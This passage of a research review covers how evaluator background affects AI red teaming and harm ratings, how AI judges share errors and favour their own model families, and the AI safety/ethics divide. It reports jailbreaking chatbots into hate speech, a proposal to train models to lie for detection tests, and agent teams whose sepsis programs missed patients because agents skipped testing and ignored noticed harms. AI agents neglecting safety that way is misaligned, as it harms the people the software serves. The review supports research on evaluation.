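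The effect of perspective is easier to see in a study of social scientists. In *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration* (2024), George Borjas and Nate Breznau analysed the work of 158 researchers in 71 teams. All the teams used the same data to answer the same question, whether immigration affects public support for welfare programmes, and the researchers had stated their views on immigration policy beforehand. The teams' 1,253 estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it raised support for welfare, while teams that opposed it tended to find that it lowered support.

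Luck can't easily explain a pattern that follows the researchers' opinions. The teams chose different statistical models, and other participants gave lower marks to the methods of teams with strong views on either side. Nobody assigned the opinions at random, so something else about the researchers might explain part of the link. But ten teams with the same opinion could have agreed and given a reader false confidence. A team with the opposite opinion would have shown how much the answer depended on the choice of model, though not which answer was right.

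### Separating luck, skill and standards

When two red teamers find mostly different errors, an AI company can test whether chance explains the difference. With automated attackers, it can run the same attacker twice. If those two runs overlap as little as runs of two different attackers, chance explains the difference, and running either attacker more times will work as well as using both. Human testers remember what they found last time, so the company would have to compare two people with the same training instead.

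To find differences in standards, the company can give each red teamer the other's list and ask why they didn't report the items missing from their own. They may never have thought to try something, or may have seen it and thought it was fine. The company can then plant flaws to check whether particular red teamers keep missing the same kinds.

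## How the background of human evaluators changes what is found in AI systems

A company that compares two red teamers' lists may learn that they find different flaws, but not whether their backgrounds are the reason. Several recent studies, mostly led by Google DeepMind, have examined the effect of background more directly. They concern hate speech, stereotypes and offensive pictures, where a person's background seems especially likely to matter. It could affect which flaws people look for, how many they find, and whether they recognise the flaws they see.

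### Choosing what to look for

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Of these, 170 tested only for risks that their makers had defined in advance, and only two tested for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Just 72 specified which risks they left out.

Professional training seems to affect how people approach red teaming. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that the researchers they interviewed treated it either as exploration or as classification, depending partly on their discipline.

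Different red-teaming projects look for different problems. When Weidinger and colleagues sorted conversations by theme, 476 of the 3,883 from the DEF CON contest concerned passwords and account security, compared with 9 of the 3,767 from Anthropic's project. Requests for help with malicious acts made up 797 of Anthropic's conversations but only 35 of DEF CON's. The participants' backgrounds are one possible explanation, since DEF CON is a hacker convention, but the two groups also attacked different models in different settings.

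Detailed instructions can broaden the search for failures without adding or replacing evaluators. Weidinger and colleagues told red teamers which combination of race and gender to target, and found that the chatbot they tested was more likely to produce hateful or stereotyped replies about some groups of non-White women. No single race or gender stood out, so testing race and gender separately would have missed this.

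For *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) recruited students at universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab to test programs that turn written prompts into pictures. More than 500 students submitted 26,139 pictures that they considered harmful. The researchers compared these with 3,025 submissions to Adversarial Nibbler, an earlier online challenge open to anyone. They estimate that 57 per cent of the challenge's participants came from North America.

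The students' choice of targets varied by region. Religion came up more often in the Indian submissions, and race or ethnicity in the Nigerian and Ghanaian ones. All four groups filled in the same form and had similar training, so these differences are fairly good evidence that local concerns influenced what the students looked for, although the universities recruited and paid them differently. The regions also shared themes such as violence, nudity and stereotypes about professions.

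The comparison with the earlier challenge is less informative because the students had been coached. They attended workshops on AI harms and practised writing prompts based on local metaphors and symbols. The researchers met the students' supervisors every week and encouraged longer prompts that drew on the students' own lives. Americans might also have produced more varied prompts with the same help. Cultural references appeared in 74 per cent of prompts in the earlier challenge and 58 per cent of the students' prompts. Many of those in the earlier challenge were to art, whereas the students referred more often to food, places, rituals and social life.

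### Finding different flaws

Only 83 of the students' roughly 20,500 different prompts had also appeared in the earlier challenge. People rarely write exactly the same sentence, so this small overlap isn't strong evidence that the students found different flaws. If one tester asks for "a clever professor" and another for "a famous physicist", and both get only elderly White men, they have found the same flaw with different prompts.

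The students' prompts hardly overlapped between regions either, though many of their themes were the same. The counts of distinct prompts from each region add up to fewer than 100 more than the number of distinct prompts across all four, so very few prompts can have come from more than one region.

Rastogi and colleagues also made a map that placed prompts with similar meanings close together. A large share of the earlier challenge's prompts lay far from any of the students' prompts, but one participant submitted most of these. The map is therefore weaker evidence of a difference between Americans and Ghanaians than it seems.

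The flaws themselves are better evidence. Students could choose "other" if none of the form's categories fitted, and explain what was wrong. A program asked for an Ewe surgeon performing heart surgery drew a White man operating on a sheep. The Ewe are an ethnic group in Ghana, but an evaluator who had never heard of them might accept the image as a correct picture of a vet. In Punjab, students noticed the Hindu goddess Saraswati holding a guitar instead of a veena, and pictures of the festival of Holi for prompts about Diwali.

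Other complaints concerned manners, religion and luck. A student in Karnataka asked for a picture of Indian children greeting their elders with respect, and objected that the child shook hands instead of touching the elder's feet. Others flagged people wearing sandals in a temple, a man waving with his left hand in a Ghanaian picture, and a monitor lizard inside a house, which some people consider a very bad omen.

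Local knowledge helped the students recognise some of these problems, but the examples don't show how many people elsewhere would have missed them. To find out, researchers would have to show the same pictures to both groups. The list of problems is probably also incomplete. Rastogi and colleagues left Nigeria out of this analysis because its students wrote so few comments, and they used a language model to group the remaining comments. They warn that the model may have missed whole themes, especially non-Western ones.

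The STAR project of 2024 compared attackers in a more controlled way. Weidinger and colleagues asked red teamers to make a chatbot produce hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group, and planned for members of that group to carry out half of the attacks. Members got the chatbot to break the rule they were targeting in 26 per cent of attempts, and outsiders in 29 per cent. When breaking any rule counted, the rates were 41 per cent for members and 35 per cent for outsiders. Neither difference was statistically significant.

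So belonging to a group gave people no clear advantage in provoking hateful replies about it, at least among Americans writing in English. But members and outsiders may still have found different things at equal success rates, as the programmer and the linguist did in the earlier example. Members might have exposed obscure stereotypes, for instance, while outsiders exposed well-known ones.

### Judging hateful conversations

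Background made more difference when people judged the results. In the same project, raters from the targeted group decided that the chatbot had broken the rule in 45 per cent of cases. For the other raters, Weidinger and colleagues give 30 per cent in the text of their paper but 39 in one table and 38 in another, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

The tables are also inconsistent. They list the other raters at 40 or 41 per cent for hate speech and 41 per cent for stereotypes, but give a combined rate lower than both, which is impossible. The real gap is therefore probably between 4 and 7 percentage points, not 15.

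Most of the difference came from hate speech, where members of the group saw a violation in 50 per cent of cases and other raters in about 41 per cent. For stereotypes the figures were 44 and 41 per cent, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

Members of the group objected to different things than outsiders did, rather than simply being stricter. They objected more often to indirect references and to flattering stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's offensive remark, and more willing to excuse a reply that included a disclaimer.

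Two features of the design weaken the result. Only 17 per cent of the conversations were rated by both kinds of rater, so the comparison is mostly between judgments of different conversations. The instructions also told matched raters that lived experience makes members of a group the best judges of harm to it. Raters who had just read this may have felt that the researchers expected them to object.

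### Thirty groups and a thousand pictures

For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) collected many more judgments of each output. Their dataset, DIVE, contains 1,000 prompts and pictures from the Adversarial Nibbler challenge. They recruited 637 raters in 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnic categories. Each person judged about 50 pictures, scoring from 0 to 4 how harmful they found each one and how harmful they thought others would find it.

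The average differences between groups were small. A Black rater had a 57 per cent chance of giving a higher score for personal harm than a White rater, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. The figure was 55 per cent for women compared with men, and 50.3 per cent for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. The gaps between groups narrowed when raters estimated how harmful others would find a picture.

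Individual raters disagreed a great deal. Agreement among all raters was 0.24, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Of the groups defined by two traits, young Black raters were the most cohesive, and their agreement with each other was 1.39 times their agreement with everyone else. For young raters in general, that ratio was 1.04. For most groups, knowing a rater's demographics would hardly help predict their verdict on a particular picture.

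Small differences between groups can still change whether a picture is flagged when its score is close to the cutoff. Rastogi and colleagues tested this by simulating panels of five, similar in size to those used in real evaluations. For each picture, they drew five ratings at random from one group, such as South Asian raters, and five from everyone else. A panel flagged the picture if its five ratings averaged above the cutoff. They repeated the draw 100 times and counted the pictures that the South Asian panel flagged and the other panel passed in at least half of the draws.

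Of the 450 pictures in DIVE's bias category, the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups of raters each flagged 24 to 28 (about 5 or 6 per cent) that the remaining raters passed. White raters passed 17 that the remaining raters flagged. A company with an all-White panel could therefore have missed some pictures that a panel of raters from other groups would have caught.

However, repeating the draw removes less luck than it seems. Each picture had about 32 ratings, only about six of them from any one ethnic group, so every draw of five contains nearly the same ratings. If those six people happened to be strict, the picture could end up on the list even if the groups had identical standards. Shuffling the ethnic labels and rerunning the simulation would show how many pictures would make the list by luck alone.

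Rastogi and colleagues also compared their raters with professional policy raters, trained to apply written safety guidelines, and with two automatic classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma. The policy raters and both classifiers all passed 307 of the 450 bias pictures. Judged against the diverse raters' most common score, all three missed a high proportion of the bias cases. The researchers suggest that current evaluations may miss problems that diverse raters are better at finding.

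The policy raters looked lenient partly because of how the pictures were chosen. The researchers selected pictures that people disagreed about, and gave priority to those where the policy raters had overruled the person who submitted them. All five policy raters had rated 366 of the 1,000 pictures safe. A majority had rated only 24 per cent unsafe, compared with about 53 per cent in the full Adversarial Nibbler collection.

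The classifiers weren't used to choose the pictures, so their misses are better evidence of a blind spot. But the selection removed many clear cases that the classifiers would probably have caught.

Nobody recorded the policy raters' demographics. If they did miss biased pictures, the cause could be their backgrounds or the guidelines they had to follow. A company would need to know which before deciding whether to hire different raters or rewrite the guidelines. The diverse raters were also less varied than the 30 groups suggest. All of them lived in the United States or Britain, and the "East Asian" category included people from the Middle East.

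### Missed errors and different values

When a minority of evaluators flags something that the others pass, giving the others the missing facts can again help to tell a missed error from a difference in values. The students' pictures include an example of each. Anyone who learns that the Ewe are a people will agree that a picture of a man operating on a sheep is a mistake. But the student who objected to the lizard had asked for a lizard in a house, and someone who learns about the omen may still see nothing wrong with the picture. Rastogi and colleagues call such conflicts between local norms and standard safety categories "normative dissonance", and leave open how developers should respond.

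Scores alone seldom show whether a group flags more pictures because its members recognise an insult or because they judge harm more strictly. Black raters in DIVE gave an average score of 1.20 for personal harm, against 0.77 for White raters, and a general tendency to give higher scores would push some borderline pictures over the threshold. The form let people answer "unsure" and say that they lacked the cultural context. That identifies gaps in knowledge that people are aware of, but someone who doesn't know that a phrase is an insult will confidently pass it.

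Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, used the DIVE ratings to compare each group's scores with those of the rest of the crowd and with those of policy raters, who all followed the same guidelines. Of all the groups, Black raters agreed least with the rest of the crowd, but they did not agree least with the policy raters. The researchers suggest that the guidelines may already cover harms from the perspective of historically marginalised groups.

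If so, a written standard can preserve a minority's view that a majority vote would lose. This can be consistent with the claim that policy raters miss bias, because Mishra and colleagues measured whether people gave higher scores to the pictures that the policy raters called unsafe. Two people can agree on which pictures are worst and still disagree about how bad a picture must be to count as unsafe.

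They also found that groups use the rating scale differently. Among pictures that East Asian raters most often scored between 1 and 3, those with higher scores weren't consistently more likely to have been called unsafe by policy raters. Some groups that score a picture differently may therefore agree about how harmful it is but differ on what the scores mean.

In a second dataset, of 107,620 online comments, raters aged 18 to 24 followed the crowd's judgment of toxicity most closely, while raters who considered religion important followed it less closely. The younger raters may have known the slang better, and the religious raters may have had different values, but Mishra and colleagues warn that their method can't explain why groups differ. Asking raters for their reasons would help explain the differences.

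### When to keep a disagreement, and when to settle it

In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, the philosophers Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argue that developers discard too much disagreement. They say dissent can be valuable evidence even when there is a right answer, especially if the task is complex or requires knowledge that few people have. Many developers assume instead that disagreement matters only in subjective tasks, and that a dissenter on a factual question is simply wrong. In the philosophers' hypothetical example, an evaluator notices a privacy risk because she knows of another dataset that could be combined with the AI's output, but a majority vote would discard her warning as an outlier.

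Fazelpour and Fleisher think that whether a minority view deserves to survive depends on whether the dissenter has relevant knowledge, which belonging to a marginalised group doesn't guarantee. They draw on standpoint theory, a branch of feminist philosophy. A standpoint is a set of concepts and skills that people develop by reflecting together on how society treats a group and by resisting mistreatment. Members of the group are more likely to develop it, but outsiders can too. Adding more evaluators from the right demographic may therefore give a company false confidence. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend working with community leaders, experts and advocacy groups instead.

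The weak link between demographics and scores in DIVE fits this argument. The recommendation is hard to follow, though, because there is no simple test of whether somebody has the relevant standpoint. Advocacy groups also attract people with particular opinions, so a company that recruits through them may get evaluators with more knowledge but a narrower range of values.

A more practical proposal is to collect reasons as well as scores. If a rater's explanation rests on a false belief, the company can give the score less weight. If several raters reach the same verdict for different good reasons, it can be more confident in that verdict. Fazelpour and Fleisher add that even an unresolved disagreement is useful, because it gives people a reason not to trust the final label too much.

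There is also a good case for a single standard. A chatbot either gives a reply or doesn't, and red teaming has to end in clear safety recommendations, as Weidinger and colleagues point out. Some of their raters disagreed only because they read the instructions differently. For instance, when an attacker had tricked the chatbot into a harmful reply, some raters blamed the attacker and not the chatbot. Keeping both interpretations would teach a developer little about the chatbot, and a clearer rule would remove the disagreement.

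A single standard also stops any group from having a veto. One of the students' complaints was about a picture of a Christian choir singing carols outside a mosque, which some people would find disrespectful and others hopeful. If one group's objection were always decisive, an image program would have to refuse many pictures that other people want for good reasons.

Developers can keep a record of raters' disagreements while they investigate and still apply one rule afterwards. Weidinger and colleagues had two people rate each conversation on a four-point scale and explain their ratings. If the ratings were at least two points apart, an arbitrator read both explanations and added a third rating, and the researchers kept all three. The arbitrators usually agreed partly with each side and often identified the word in the rule that had caused the disagreement, such as "promote". The researchers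 were impressed by the arbitrators' reasoning, but this doesn't show that the arbitrators' ratings were better than a majority vote.

However a company settles a conflict of values, it shouldn't count the conflict as a flaw that the other raters missed, or it will overestimate how much its new evaluators have found.

### What the work does to the people who do it

The targets of a stereotype often know it best, but red teaming requires them to provoke insults against themselves. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 South Koreans who had attended universities outside Seoul, which many Koreans look down on. Each participant spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot express prejudice against graduates of these universities, and filled in psychological questionnaires before and after.

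| Measure | Change after the session | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative feelings | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 |
| Regard for their own group | Fell | 0.47 |
| Individual self-esteem | No reliable change | – |
| Positive feelings | No reliable change | – |

Psychologists usually call an effect of 0.8 or more large. Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend further support. One described a pounding heart and began to accept the chatbot's insults, and two felt that their futures might not turn out well. The researchers had already turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, so a less carefully screened group might have fared worse.

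Many participants also valued the work. Fourteen wanted more time, and Kim and colleagues report that taking part gave people a greater sense of agency because they saw themselves as protecting others from harmful AI. Nobody reported lasting distress. But the study had no comparison group of people from prestigious universities, so it can't separate the distress caused by being the target of cruel remarks from the distress caused by reading them for 45 minutes.

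Support may be necessary in larger projects too. The budget for the students in Punjab included a counsellor, and Rastogi and colleagues report that about 39 per cent of them used the service, though some may have gone for reasons unrelated to the project.

A company could reduce the burden on members of a targeted group by having outsiders or automated attackers provoke the hateful replies, and asking members to judge a limited number of them. The STAR results offer some support for this, since members were no better than outsiders at attacking but did judge hate speech differently. But the company would still need members to suggest what to look for, or it would miss stereotypes that outsiders have never heard of.

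### Beyond social harms

These studies concern social harms and don't test whether a more varied team would be better at discovering that a model deceives its users, can help build a weapon, or has a technical fault. A rater's ethnicity may affect whether they recognise a slur, but it has no obvious bearing on whether they notice a flaw in a computer program.

Differences in profession are more promising. Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that testing a model for biological risks requires several kinds of expertise, including technical knowledge, an understanding of what attackers can do, and experience of adversarial testing. They did not test this claim in an experiment. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which medical professionals who joined the red teaming of healthcare AI identified critical clinical risks that technical teams had overlooked. The railway experiment described earlier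 gives some support for mixing methods to find technical faults, at least in ordinary software.

Deception would be harder to study because evaluators may disagree about whether a model is deceiving them. Researchers could avoid this problem by training several models to lie about particular subjects, then giving the models to teams of programmers and to teams that also include a fraud investigator or a psychologist. If every team had the same number of people and hours, the researchers could compare which lies each kind of team missed.

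## AI models as judges of other AI models

Human raters are slow and expensive, so companies also have AI models grade each other. An AI judge receives a prompt containing the grading instructions, a user's request and one or two model replies. It returns a score, a yes or no, or a choice between two replies. Often it has no answer key and must rely on what it learned in training.

AI judges are cheap. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) got about 5,000 verdicts from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna for less than two dollars. Rastogi and colleagues paid each human rater in DIVE $22.50 to judge about 50 pictures.

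A single judge model can have biases, such as favoring whichever reply comes first. Researchers therefore often combine the verdicts of several models from different makers, hoping that differences in design and training data will lead to different mistakes. In an encouraging early result, Pat Verga and colleagues reported in 2024 that panels of smaller, varied models did better than single large judges on six datasets.

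### A panel of nine judges

Kohli tested this hope on nine models from seven makers: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

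The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives an effective number of 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. The nine gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 29 of those answers (9.1 per cent) were wrong, compared with about 0.02 per cent expected from independent judges.

| Task | Effective number | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Expected of nine independent judges |
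|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing sentences (MNLI, the main test) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Comparing sentences (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better reply (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel's majority vote barely beat the best judge on the main test and lost to it on the other three. But the average judge was right only 67.5 per cent of the time on the main test, so the panel did 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random. Kohli says that Verga and colleagues compared their panels with the average judge, which would explain why their results looked better. The best judge also differed between tests, with Qwen3-32B first on the main test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 first on SNLI and RewardBench. A company can't tell which judge is best without questions whose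 answers it already knows, so a panel offers some protection against choosing a poor one.

Choosing judges from different makers helped very little. The correlation between two models' errors was about 0.44 when they came from the same maker and 0.39 when they came from different makers. The three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different makers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each maker, the effective number of judges fell to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

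A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt that judged product labels for online shops. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, and the effective number was only about 2.6, but the panel still did better than each of its members.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, reused Kohli's three sets of human-labelled questions to test 32 judges, and the effective number stayed near 2. They also took panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members with judges ranked 15th or lower. The new panels were more varied and 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate, because the strongest judges had largely duplicated each other. The gains are small, and finding the right swaps requires questions with known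 answers.

### Are people more independent?

Kohli estimates that human panels have an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8, about twice that of the AI judges. But for each question, Kohli drew ten labels at random from the pool of a hundred, rather than following the same annotators from one question to the next. The estimate therefore describes a random mixture of annotators and can't show how often two particular people, such as colleagues with the same training, make the same mistakes.

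The answer key is a bigger problem, because it is whatever most of the annotators chose. If nearly all of them misread a sentence in the same way, Kohli's method marks them right, and nine models that read it correctly would appear to share an error. The human figure therefore leaves out the errors that annotators share, so it can't establish that people share fewer errors than AI models do.

Some of the models' shared errors may also not be real errors. Of the 51 sentence pairs that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the third of the questions that people disagreed on most. But the human answer key can't account for all the correlation, because the judges' errors also had a correlation of 0.44 on RewardBench, whose key doesn't depend on these annotators.

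Li and colleagues also simulated their human panels by drawing from pooled labels, and their comparison depended on the measure. The 32 judges were equivalent to 2.3 to 3.8 people when measured by how closely their votes matched the split among people, and to 4.2 to 6.5 people when measured by how varied their departures from that split were.

### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. On the first, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing among the wrong options. On the second, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

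These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so they are not error correlations of the kind Kohli measured. In one odd case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that covers both kinds of similarity. Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure first subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

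similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 90 per cent of four-option questions right. If their answers were independent, they would both be right on 81 per cent of the questions and choose the same wrong option on about 0.3 per cent, so they would agree on about 81.3 per cent by chance. If they actually agree on 87 per cent, their similarity is about 0.3. Two models that are each right half the time would agree on only 33 per cent by chance, so 87 per cent agreement gives a similarity of about 0.8. The full measure uses the probability each model assigns to every option, not just its final choice.

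*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that the correction's assumption that wrong answers spread evenly over the options raises the scores. If one wrong option is especially tempting, even models with nothing in common will tend to choose it. The correction also treats all questions as equally hard. A high score therefore doesn't prove that two models work alike internally. This hardly matters when choosing judges, because two models that choose the same wrong answers are a poor pair whatever the cause.

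More capable models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups, and question difficulty seemed to explain little of the increase. Kim and colleagues found the same trend on two leaderboards and in a test where 20 models rated job applicants.

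Mistakes in the answer keys could explain part of the trend, since two good models that both give the correct answer would count as sharing an error when the key is wrong. Kim and colleagues add that some wrong answers are nearly right, and better models may be more likely to choose them. Still, the trend gives reason to doubt that the next generation of judges will be more independent. As models improve, each makes fewer mistakes, but a second model becomes less likely to catch those that remain.

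### Judges that favour their own kind

Goel and colleagues also had nine models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families mark the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B got 51 per cent right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41 per cent.

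All nine AI judges that Goel and colleagues tested gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even when the judge and the model came from different makers. Part of this was deserved, because the models most like a good judge tend to be good themselves. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. They don't claim that similarity causes the higher marks, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar without also making it worse.

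Shared errors could produce this pattern even if judges had no preference for a familiar style. If a model gives the same wrong answer the judge would give, the judge marks it right. Kim and colleagues showed the effect by using one model's answers as the answer key for grading others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same developer, and underrated models more accurate than itself.

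Style or familiarity seems to matter as well. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families choose between pairs of replies to everyday requests. No judge saw its own replies, only those of other models in its family and models from other families. The researchers measured how much more support each family's replies got from that family's judge than from the other three judges. The difference was 3.4 points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma, with the other two in between. Simply comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families would have made Qwen look heavily biased just because its replies were good.

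Replies from a judge's own family were also much more predictable to it, word by word. Controlling for this predictability removed 61 per cent of the effect, although Awuni and colleagues don't conclude that familiarity caused it. Replacing a panel balanced across the four families with one with a different mix changed 18.5 per cent of the outcomes.

*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found that five of six judges favoured their own answers, but Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost no such preference.

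### Checks on newer models

Most of the models in these studies are now old. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four releases of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7. They asked some judges the same question several times and took a majority vote. On a test designed to mislead judges, the errors in repeated votes had a correlation of at least 0.94 for Qwen3 and about 0.7 for MiniMax, so the extra votes hardly improved accuracy. Juries of models from different families also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

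*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), which covers GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 among others, found that an answer that changed when researchers varied the input had about eight times the odds of being wrong. But 60 per cent of errors were answers that stayed the same. Combining models didn't expose these errors reliably, because different models often shared them.

In the most recent check, Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether a judge with a different design would make different mistakes. They took Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text, and collected 84 of its most confident errors. They then gave the same items to GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. These judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent expected if their errors were independent. For Perplexity's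 Decider, a second model of Jev's type, the figures were 86.5 and 48 per cent.

More expensive models didn't solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro together repeated 95 per cent of Jev's confident errors and 80 per cent of the Decider's. No jury was reliably more accurate than its best member. However, many of these "errors" are open to dispute. Several people had rated 72 of Jev's 84 items, and they disagreed with each other on 62 of those. Rao and Callison-Burch also left out the makers' flagship models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

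Discussion between judges does not reliably improve their verdicts either. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that small models that debated their verdicts never did better than the strongest debater did alone.

### Asking a model to play a human group

If AI judges are too alike, a company might try asking one model to play many different people. Rastogi and colleagues tried this with the pictures in DIVE, giving a small Gemma model, with 4 billion parameters, the same instructions as the human raters and telling it to answer as, say, an Asian woman over 43. The correlation between its scores and people's rose from 0.024, almost nothing, without a demographic description to about 0.23 with one. Adding examples of human ratings made no consistent difference, and the researchers describe the model's ability to simulate people as low.

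Even a perfect imitation would have scored well below 1, because each group supplied only about one rating per picture and DIVE's raters often disagreed.

The rise to 0.23 also doesn't show that the model captured the differences between groups. The correlations for the broad groups of age, gender and ethnicity all lay between 0.21 and 0.26, and the longer prompt may have led the model to rate more like people in general. Researchers could check this by testing whether the model's scores when prompted to answer as a young Black woman match those of young Black women better than those of older White men. Larger models may do better, but until one passes such a test, simulated panels can't replace human raters.

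### Teams in which nobody is responsible

Several copies of a model can also do worse than a single copy, for a reason unrelated to blind spots. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a lone AI agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, they had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient under $1,000, but it was impossible to do both.

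The teams' programs missed more patients than the lone agents' programs did. The share of cases they caught was 59 percentage points lower with Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, 36 points lower with Opus 4.7, and only about 1 point lower with the weaker Sonnet 4.6. In each comparison, the lone agent and the team members were copies of the same model, so shared blind spots can't explain the gap.

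Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the teams' worse results to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have observed in bystanders who each leave it to someone else to help. Each programmer on a team had one piece of the program to write. Compared with lone agents, teams less often tested the finished program, less often noticed that it would harm patients, and less often tried to fix it when they did notice. Across the models, lone agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams, and adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points.

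The Claude model that identified the behaviours in that analysis had access to each run's outcome as well as the transcripts, which may have influenced its labels. The explanation worked less well for a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. The teams did worse there too, by 3 to 17 points, but the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

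Having the agents check each other's work didn't reliably help, whether the reviewers were specialists, fellow programmers or the manager. Telling the reviewers to look for safety problems didn't reliably help either. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with the authority to change anyone's work, helped, though more with some models than others. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with written safety requirements. The agents were all Claude models, and they were building things rather than evaluating other systems, so teams of evaluators may behave differently.

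When a team of AI evaluators that are all copies of one model misses a flaw, the company can find out whether the problem is the team's organization or the model itself by giving the whole job to a single copy several times. If the single copy usually finds the flaw, the team needs a member who is responsible for the overall result. If it keeps missing the flaw, a member with that responsibility running on the same model will probably miss it too, and the company needs a different kind of evaluator.

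## Whether the communities that study AI risk correct each other

Evaluators take many of their ideas about what to test from researchers who study AI's risks. If those researchers overlook a danger, red teamers and AI judges will probably not look for it either. Two of these research communities, AI safety and AI ethics, each accuse the other of overlooking something important. They could correct each other, much as a linguist notices what a programmer misses, but only if each listens to the other.

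### Two communities and their complaints

AI safety researchers mostly worry about what very capable systems might do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an AI far more intelligent than people could escape human control and cause our extinction. Other researchers turned such worries into technical problems, such as reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its makers wanted.

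AI ethics researchers mostly study harm that AI systems already cause, such as a hiring program that favours men. They tend to blame the data, companies and institutions behind a system as much as its code, and they ask whose values the system serves.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, summarise the main complaint about each field. Ethics researchers say that safety research diverts money, talent and attention from people whom AI is harming now to speculative catastrophes. The complaint about ethics research is that it is hard to use, because engineers can't tell from a call for justice or inclusivity what to change in a model.

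Both complaints are partly about facts. Someone could measure whether money for research on extinction comes out of budgets for research on discrimination, or whether engineers manage to follow the recommendations of ethics papers. But people could agree on those facts and still disagree about how much a small chance of extinction matters compared with an injustice that is certain.

The two communities also work on some of the same problems under different names. Ethics researchers want companies to explain automated decisions to the people affected, while safety researchers try to understand what happens inside a model. Much red teaming belongs to both fields. For example, testing whether a jailbreak can make a chatbot produce hate speech addresses both a safety problem and an ethics problem.

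### How often they write papers together

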